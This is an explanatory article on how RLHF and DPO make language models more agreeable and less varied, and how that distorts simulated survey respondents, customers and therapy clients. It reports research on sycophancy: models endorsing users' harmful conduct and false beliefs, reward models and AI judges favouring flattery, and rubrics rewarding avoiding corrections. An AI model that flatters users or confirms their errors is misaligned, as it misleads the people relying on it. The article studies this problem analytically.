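# How preference-based fine-tuning changes what language models say, and what this does to simulated people

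## What preference-based fine-tuning is, and how models are used to simulate people

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text, collect judgements of which of two or more replies to the same request is better, and train the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. Much of the warmth and politeness of modern assistants comes from this stage. It has also become a concern for researchers and companies that use the same models to simulate survey respondents, customers, and clients for students practising therapy. Real people in those roles can be impatient or hostile, and they differ a great deal from one another. A model trained to give well-liked replies may not reproduce that hostility or those differences.

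### From text predictor to assistant

Every assistant begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after the words "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To write a passage, the computer draws one word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

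Nothing in that procedure makes a model answer a question and then stop. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model (a base model trained further to act as an assistant), names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

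Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference-based fine-tuning. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example replies word by word, and so picks up the question-and-answer format. In the best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between replies so that it can score new ones. The language model then writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training usually also includes a KL penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

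According to Lambert, this stage differs from SFT in that it evaluates whole replies instead of single words, and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. He describes its effect as largely one of style, and gives the example of two answers to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one gives much the same practical advice, but first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful.

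The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the reward depends on a test, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers mix the stages in different proportions. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale training on reasoning problems a central stage and brought preference rewards back in at the end. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. When a released assistant behaves differently from its base model, the difference could therefore come from any of these steps or a combination of them, and only an experiment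 that separates the stages can attribute it to preference training.

### One prompt, two kinds of continuation

If a base model completed the hypothetical prompt "The airline refused Dana a refund. She wrote back:" a hundred times, the results would probably vary widely. Dana might demand a manager in capital letters, ask whether she can at least have the taxes back, threaten to dispute the charge with her bank, or write "fine" and give up. A few continuations might stop being Dana's message and turn into a forum thread about consumer rights.

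An assistant told to play Dana is more likely to thank the agent for explaining the policy, say she understands, and ask whether a travel credit might be possible. It may well write some version of that letter in most of the hundred attempts.

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all the replies it could make to a prompt. Dana's has shifted towards agreeable, polite and conciliatory replies, which is called *tone shift*. It is also concentrated on fewer replies than real customers would give, which is called *loss of spread*, or mode collapse when it is extreme. The two often occur together, but a model could also write a hundred different letters that are all courteous, which is tone shift alone, or write the same furious letter a hundred times, which is loss of spread alone.

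Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer an account of why a base model starts out broad. Its training text comes from very many writers, so it has in effect to guess who is speaking before it can guess what comes next. In simplified form:

p(reply | context) = Σ p(reply | context, speaker) × p(speaker | context)

where the sum runs over possible speakers. "The airline refused Dana a refund" rules out few of them, so the replies vary widely. Post-training, on this account, largely fixes the speaker: one consistent assistant's voice, whatever the context. Kang and colleagues give an example from a travel-planning task, in which the simulated user has a private list of wishes and the other party opens by asking how they are. The human participant answered that they were fine, thanks. So did a base model. A post-trained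 model said it was good and then asked for places to visit, with outdoor seating and precautions against COVID. Nothing in that reply is rude or wrong. It is simply more forthcoming than a person making small talk.

### Average, spread and the distance between distributions

Two quantities help to keep the changes apart. Total variation distance (TVD) compares two distributions, p and q, over the same list of answers:

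TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Entropy describes one distribution by itself:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when every response is the same and highest when all the answers are equally common. With five possible answers, the maximum is 2.32 bits.

Suppose a survey asks passengers in Dana's position how much they agree that the airline treated them fairly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The figures are invented.

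| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Strongly disagree | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 Disagree | 30% | 65% | 15% |
| 3 Neither | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 Agree | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 Strongly agree | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.65 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.13 | 0.93 | 2.13 |
| TVD from people | – | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Model A matches the human average exactly, but it produces no angry or satisfied passengers, so an airline that used it to estimate how many complaints to expect would be badly wrong. Model B has the human percentages in reverse order, so its spread is exactly right, but its answers are favorable overall where the passengers' were unfavorable.

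B is closer to the people than A is by TVD because TVD treats the five answers as unordered. It measures how much probability is on the wrong answers but ignores how far they are from the right ones. A simulation therefore needs to be checked on its average and spread as well as its overall distance.

Guessing 20% for every answer would give a TVD of 0.20, better than either model. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, bases its score on this comparison. A perfect match scores 100, a model no better than the even guess scores 0, and a model that does worse scores below 0, as A and B both would here.

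Writers use "alignment" in two senses. In safety work it means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend, without doing harm. In simulation research it often means a match between simulated and human answers, which is how *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, uses it. Hu and colleagues use both senses, describing a trade-off between alignment and simulation and elsewhere calling a score of 100 "perfect alignment". The same training could therefore make a model more aligned in the first sense and less aligned in the second. "Fidelity" is a clearer word for the second sense, meaning how closely simulated behaviour matches measured human behaviour. Argyle and colleagues had earlier used "algorithmic fidelity" in a slightly narrower sense, to mean whether the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups.

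### What people use simulated people for

Most simulations use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. The prompt can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which advises researchers to look beyond such prompts.

In an early demonstration from survey research, Argyle and colleagues turned the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys into short first-person descriptions and had GPT-3, a model released in 2020, complete each person's answers. They called the result a silicon sample. The survey determined how many people of each background there were, and the model supplied only their responses. This corrected for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. The method is now used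 commercially. 50+1 (2026), explaining why it does not collect synthetic polls, describes a "poll" by the company Aaru whose respondents were all artificial agents. Simulated respondents that agree too readily inflate support for whatever the question proposes, which hides how many people object. If their answers vary too little, a minority view can disappear from the results. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that some answers appear nearly universal among synthetic respondents.

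Simulated participants in experiments have a better record, at least for averages. Anthis and colleagues cite a test across 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after adjustment for measurement error. A model could achieve this even if its tone had shifted considerably. If it is too agreeable by the same amount in the treatment and control groups, the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. The error doesn't cancel when the treatment itself appeals to agreeableness. Anthis and colleagues mention a finding that GPT-4 is more trusting than people in trust experiments and that, unlike people, it complies when simply told to trust the other player.

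Their example of lost spread is a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gains 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices were spread across the range, with a median of 17. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a more modest use, the pilot study, in which simulated participants try out an experiment so that researchers can see whether different groups understand a question in the same way. The danger is that simulated participants may go along with a bad question that would confuse real people, so the pilot would miss the problem.

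A *user simulator* plays the customer or user so that developers can test or train another AI system. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that gives it a name, a goal and sometimes a mood ("You are in debt and sad today, but very brief"). The customer-service agent under test has access to a database and a policy document. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database ended in the one correct state and whether the agent passed on the required information. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

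Refusing a customer's request is hard because customers argue. If a simulated customer accepts the first refusal, the agent passes without being tested on whether it would keep to the policy when a customer argues. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put real people in the customer's place and call the simulated version an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. Developers who train an agent against such a simulator also risk making the agent good at serving customers who behave unlike real ones.

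Excess cooperation may do the most direct harm when models play clients for clinicians to practise on. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes that nearly every real counselling client resists to some degree, for instance by withholding something the counsellor has asked about. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated clients disclose too readily, accept the therapist's reinterpretations without a struggle and resolve their central problem in a single session. As a result, trainees never meet realistic resistance, AI therapists tested on these clients score too well, and synthetic transcripts lack the difficulty of real therapy.

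One of the 30 simulated patients in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is a 24-year-old woman with depression. She expresses thoughts of self-harm but plays down how serious they are, and she opens up only gradually, in response to empathy. If the model playing her reveals everything at the first question, the student gets no practice in drawing her out. Similarly, in negotiation practice, a simulated counterpart who concedes early teaches the learner that any opening demand will work.

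In the last kind of use, simulated people mostly interact with one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews platforms ranging from Smallville, a sandbox town of 25 agents, to AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000. Each agent's output becomes another's input, so a small bias towards accommodation can build up over many exchanges. A researcher who sees a divided population reach agreement may credit the network's structure or the policy under study, when the cause was that every agent ran on the same model with this bias. Taillandier and colleagues call this artificial consensus. They consider language-model agents useful in serious games and, under some conditions, for exploring hypotheses, but they reject using unconstrained models for precise forecasting. They also warn that agents given varied profiles may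 still converge on the same socially approved answers, so researchers have to check for this directly.

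## Why raters and reward models favour agreeable replies

Preference-based fine-tuning makes a model more agreeable only if agreeable replies score well, which might happen for three reasons. The people who compare replies may like agreement and courtesy. Their instructions may tell them to mark down hostile or harmful text, regardless of their own taste. And the reward model, which has to score replies that no person has compared, may overrate agreeable ones. Most studies measure some mixture of the three, but the distinction matters for undoing the effect, because hiring different raters won't change the instructions or fix a badly fitted reward model.

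### From a rater's choice to a score

Suppose that Dana, the airline passenger, asks an assistant for advice. The airline refused her a refund, she called the agent a thief and hung up, and she now wonders whether she was in the wrong. A rater has to choose between two replies. Both explain how to appeal, but one also tells her that anyone would have been frustrated, while the other tells her that the agent didn't write the policy and deserves an apology.

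*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes an excerpt from the instructions OpenAI gave the raters who judged InstructGPT's final outputs. Replies had to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and on most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness counted for more than helpfulness. Raters could still prefer a much more helpful reply that was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" fields such as therapy.

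Instructions like these don't determine which of Dana's two replies is better, because both are harmless and useful. The rater has to rely on personal judgement, which may not be very firm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often have no settled preference to report and make up an answer on the spot from the context.

All that survives of this is a label marking the winner. To fit a reward model r, developers usually assume that the chance of a win depends on the difference between the two scores:

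P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters picked the consoling reply to Dana, its score would end up about 0.4 points higher than the other reply's.

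A rater leaves the same label whether they picked that reply because it explained the appeal more clearly or because they wanted Dana to feel better. The reward model can learn the difference only from patterns across many thousands of pairs. If consoling replies also tend to be clearer, it may learn to reward consolation itself.

Developers seldom ask raters whether a reply sounds like something a real person would write. The raters are judging an assistant, and most would reasonably want it to be civil. That preference becomes a problem when someone asks the same model to write what a real person would say, as in Dana's side of the phone call.

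### What raters like, and how much

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to predict from those features which reply the human chose. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

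In this dataset, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs had a modest effect, but it was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

Raters who don't like flattery can still favour agreement because they don't know the facts. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were judging on behalf of somebody else. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

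*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and judged whether the claim was valid. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' replies to their own messages. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and aims to capture differences in values. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

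| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is much weaker than a general appetite for flattery, though it could still produce a large shift if training optimises for it strongly enough. Some of the preference is also justified, because agreeing with a valid factual claim is correct.

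Invalid moral claims are a better test, and on these the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned heavily towards the reply that took the user's side, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocols put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter reacts to a reply to their own message, which is close to Dana's position, while an annotator on a study of values may be more detached. The team audited the labels without training a model on them, so these figures measure the preference in the labels but not how much of it a model would learn.

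The evidence that raters favour a pleasant tone is even weaker than the evidence that they favour agreement with a claim. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found almost no correlation in HH-RLHF between a reply being preferred and either its positive sentiment (0.017) or its number of politeness markers (−0.007). Preferred replies were slightly more often joyful or loving, and rejected ones were slightly more often angry.

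One of their examples helps to explain why. A user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The losing reply is glad that the user is enjoying it and asks how they feel when they don't drink. The winning reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. Here the more agreeable reply lost, and both were gentle. Raters can't express much of a preference for politeness when both options are already polite, so a near-zero correlation doesn't show that they would be indifferent to a rude reply. (Raters also seem to lean towards familiar wording, but that bears more on loss of spread than on tone.)

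People may value agreement more when the quarrel is their own. In 2026 Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study in *Science* of how chatbots advise people on personal conflicts. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they first compared the replies of 11 models with those of people. Some prompts asked for general advice, and 2,000 were based on posts to a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Across both kinds of prompt, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. When the prompts described harmful conduct, including deceit and lawbreaking, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

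More than 2,400 participants then talked to sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of an AI, some about a dilemma written for them and some about a conflict of their own. They found the sycophantic replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Those replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. Participants rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the flattery.

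These participants were users, not paid raters, and the experiment can't establish that preferences like theirs produced the 49%. It does suggest that training on users' own ratings of personal advice would make a model's replies more agreeable. The first half of the study is more directly relevant to simulation, because a model asked to play the forum's readers would excuse far too many of the posters.

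### Rules against hostile text

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It resembles a survey because it collects, filters and adds up people's judgements, but it has serious faults as one. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and they filter out or collapse disagreement. If four raters in ten thought that Dana needed telling off, a majority label would record that she didn't and leave out their view.

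Preference-based fine-tuning resembles content moderation because the instructions determine which kinds of text a model may produce. A rater who marks down a threat because the guidelines require it isn't reporting a personal dislike of threats, just as a moderator who removes one from a website isn't. D'Alonzo and colleagues add that such constraints are hard to examine once they are deeply embedded in a model. They read OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that the company discloses too little for outsiders to evaluate its choices.

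How much the rules contribute depends on the developer. Coyne (2026) contrasts Anthropic, which let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves, with DeepMind, which gave raters explicit rules, including one against threatening statements. Coyne also distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about some fact, or deciding with their own authority as representatives of the public. Raters' taste for soft answers is noise if they are only there to apply the designers' standard, but developers should respect it if the raters have authority of their own.

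Oprea and Bâra found that the most toxic replies in HH-RLHF were more often rejected than chosen. They also gave reward models extra features of each reply, one at a time, and a toxicity score helped most. It raised their best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since Anthropic left so much to the crowdworkers, this penalty for toxicity could come from their own dislike of abuse as easily as from any instruction, and the dataset can't show which.

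Reward models can favour agreeable replies even when the rules for raters don't forbid hostility outright. The InstructGPT instructions gave "not writing sexual or violent content if it's not asked for" as an example of harmless behaviour, which leaves room for a furious letter that the user has requested. But when a reward model is trained mostly on replies in an assistant's own voice, its training data probably contains few cases where fury was the right answer.

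Developers now often use an AI judge, a language model that chooses between replies by following a written rubric. The rubric then replaces both the rater and the rater's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

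The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against 20 such rubrics and against 20 that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the second. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was still widening. The team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. So a kindly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

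### What the reward model gets wrong

To identify errors that come from the reward model, a researcher has to have people and models judge the same pairs of replies. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this with pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. A language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. The questions used to test sycophancy included an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted as the human choice.

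Across the five features, models' choices did not match the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, with mismatches on more than half the pairs. The training data may partly explain the result for jargon. Raters had chosen the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it, and this slight imbalance may be enough for a reward model to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

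For sycophancy, by contrast, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, if anything slightly less often. On this measure, the reward models added no preference for flattery. They still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the flattering version much more often, roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces raters with an AI judge to save money may therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

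Agreeing with a user's wrong answer is a more serious form of sycophancy than flattering their question, and here reward models make errors of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the right answer its highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models scored that wrong answer higher than the right one in 24% to 63% of cases.

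Three of the five reward models shared a training pipeline and differed only in their base model, yet their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Differences between raters can't explain that variation. Fein and colleagues also tried a simple fix, which was to find the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a bias and subtract it. This reduced the biases about length and hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

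The bias against hedging also matters for simulation. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Real survey respondents and customers are often unsure, so a reward model with this bias pushes a language model to sound less like them.

Sharma and colleagues had found similar errors in the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on AI judgements. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers also found sycophancy in the language model before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

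*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models and four AI judges on warm and cold versions of replies to questions about family, religion and other values. When given no information about the user, they tended to choose the colder, more formal version, and most also preferred the longer one. The replies were synthetic and the topics narrow, but the result suggests that reward models do not simply reward friendliness.

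It also fits the *Science* study, in which chatbots seldom told users outright that they were right and often expressed their support in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. In the reply that Stanford quotes, a model called his actions "unconventional" and traced them to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Warmth and agreement aren't wholly independent, since earlier work cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. But a simulated customer could accept every refusal in stiff, formal prose, and a test that only counted friendly words would not detect this agreeableness.

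## How training turns a preference into a shifted and narrower distribution

A reward model that gives agreeable replies slightly higher scores has no effect on a language model until developers train the language model to earn high scores. A short formula describes what this training should do and shows how a weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the language model.

### The objective and its solution

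For each prompt, RLHF aims for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of π's replies − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved away from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all possible replies y. It is 0 when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows when π often writes replies that π_ref would rarely write. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the exact solution, which earlier researchers had derived:

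π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To prove that π* is optimal, we can solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best choice is π = π*. DPO has the same solution. The formula also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes its title from this parallel.

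Suppose a base model writes Dana's answer to the airline, each possible answer is accusing, neutral or polite, and the reward model gives polite answers higher scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing | −1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Polite | +1 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
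| Entropy (bits) | – | 1.49 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

At β = 1, the three factors are 0.37, 1 and 2.72. Multiplying gives 0.07, 0.50 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39, and dividing by 1.39 gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares each factor. Both changes, the tone shift and the loss of spread, come out of the same calculation, even though nobody rewarded uniformity. (β only means something relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

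Now suppose a persona prompt says that Dana is furious, and the base model's replies become 80% accusing, 15% neutral and 5% polite. At β = 0.5, the tuned model's replies are only 17% accusing, 24% neutral and 59% polite. In the base model, the prompt raised the odds of an accusing reply over a polite one from 2:3 to 16:1, a factor of 24. Training cut those odds by a factor of about 55. For the tuned model to have odds of 16:1, the prompt would have to raise the base model's odds to roughly 870:1.

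GX-Chen and colleagues show that two replies end up equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. For the furious Dana, accusing and polite replies are equally likely at β = 0.72. A stronger penalty makes the accusing replies that fit the prompt more likely, while a weaker one favors the polite replies, which have the higher reward.

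In this case, training raises entropy instead of lowering it. The base model playing a furious Dana has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the tuned model 1.38, because training moved probability from one dominant answer to two others. Anyone who checked only the spread would find more variety and might take that for an improvement.

All of this assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the role. If raters judged how well the model played the part, the rewards might be reversed, with +1 for the accusing reply and −1 for the polite one. The tuned model would then give the accusing reply 97% of the time. If 80% was the right figure for people in Dana's position, 97% is much closer than 17%, but too high. Only equal rewards for all three replies would keep the figure at 80%, and raters who have to pick a winner aren't asked to rate the replies equally.

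### When agreement increases

The example assumed that every polite reply beats every accusing one. Real rewards overlap, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what decides the direction of the shift in that case. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, converting their β, which is the inverse of the one used above:

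change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's replies, so training increases agreement exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of reply is enough.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is stronger. Suppose half of the reference model's replies agree with the user and half correct them. Every correction scores 0. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies are feeble and score −1, while the tenth is charming and scores +3. Agreement has the lower average, −0.6, and at β = 10 its share falls from 50% to 49%. At β = 1 its share rises to 70%, because the exponential gives the few charming replies more weight than all the feeble ones combined. A developer who compared the reward model's average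 scores would have expected less sycophancy.

The size of the shift also depends on how evenly the reference model's replies are split. If the model already corrects a given mistake almost every time, training has hardly any agreeing replies to amplify.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements scored better and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all prompts, a version trained with reinforcement learning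 was more sycophantic than the SFT model.

The condition also applies to the raters' preferences. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one, and a simple win rate can point the other way. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward will favour correction. The 59% win rate that Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported for more agreeable replies in HH-RLHF therefore isn't enough to tell which way training on that data would push a model.

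Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will like seeing it confirmed. Chatbot Arena works this way, and of the datasets compared, its voters leaned furthest towards the user on invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

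Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the rest. In the example with the charming replies, λ at β = 1 is 0.85, which brings agreement back to exactly 50%. They prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the reference, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They didn't train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained hard against an unreliable one may learn to exploit its mistakes.

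This kind of penalty has a further limitation for simulation, because it protects only the behaviour someone chose to measure and holds it at the reference model's rate, which may differ from the human rate. In the table above, applying the penalty to politeness at β = 1 keeps polite replies at 30%, as intended. Accusing replies still fall from 20% to 9%, because neutral replies continue to outscore them.

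### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer the reply that consoles Dana to the one that tells her to apologise. A simulation of the raters should produce the consoling reply about 60% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that RLHF and DPO aim at something else. If a share p of raters prefers a reply, its probability in the optimal model is proportional to

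π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

The exponent comes from the Bradley–Terry scores, in which a 60:40 split corresponds to a difference of log 1.5, or about 0.4 points. The KL-penalised optimum divides this difference by β and exponentiates it, so odds of 1.5 become 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds stay at 1.5, and the majority's reply appears 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 they rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it appears 98% of the time. Even if the reference model had written the consoling reply only 5% of the time, the tuned model would write it about 75% of the time at β = 0.1.

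According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so 98% is at the mild end. Keeping every rater's vote, instead of collapsing the votes into a majority label, therefore won't by itself preserve a minority view. Even if the reward model records the split perfectly, the next stage of training will still remove it.

For an assistant, this narrowing is partly a benefit. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. If four raters in ten chose the worse explanation of an appeal because they were tired, the model shouldn't give that explanation 40% of the time. But the training calculation is the same whether those four raters were careless or had a real preference, and a simulation needs to reproduce real minority preferences.

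Slocum and colleagues' remedy, *Soft Preference Learning*, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. Written out, it rewards entropy, which spreads probability over many replies, and it penalises replies that the reference model found unlikely. A single β controls both. They give each its own weight, α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference model, and the optimum becomes proportional to

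π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gave both replies equal probability, the reply preferred by the 60% majority appears 88% of the time with α = 0.2 and 60% of the time with α = 1.

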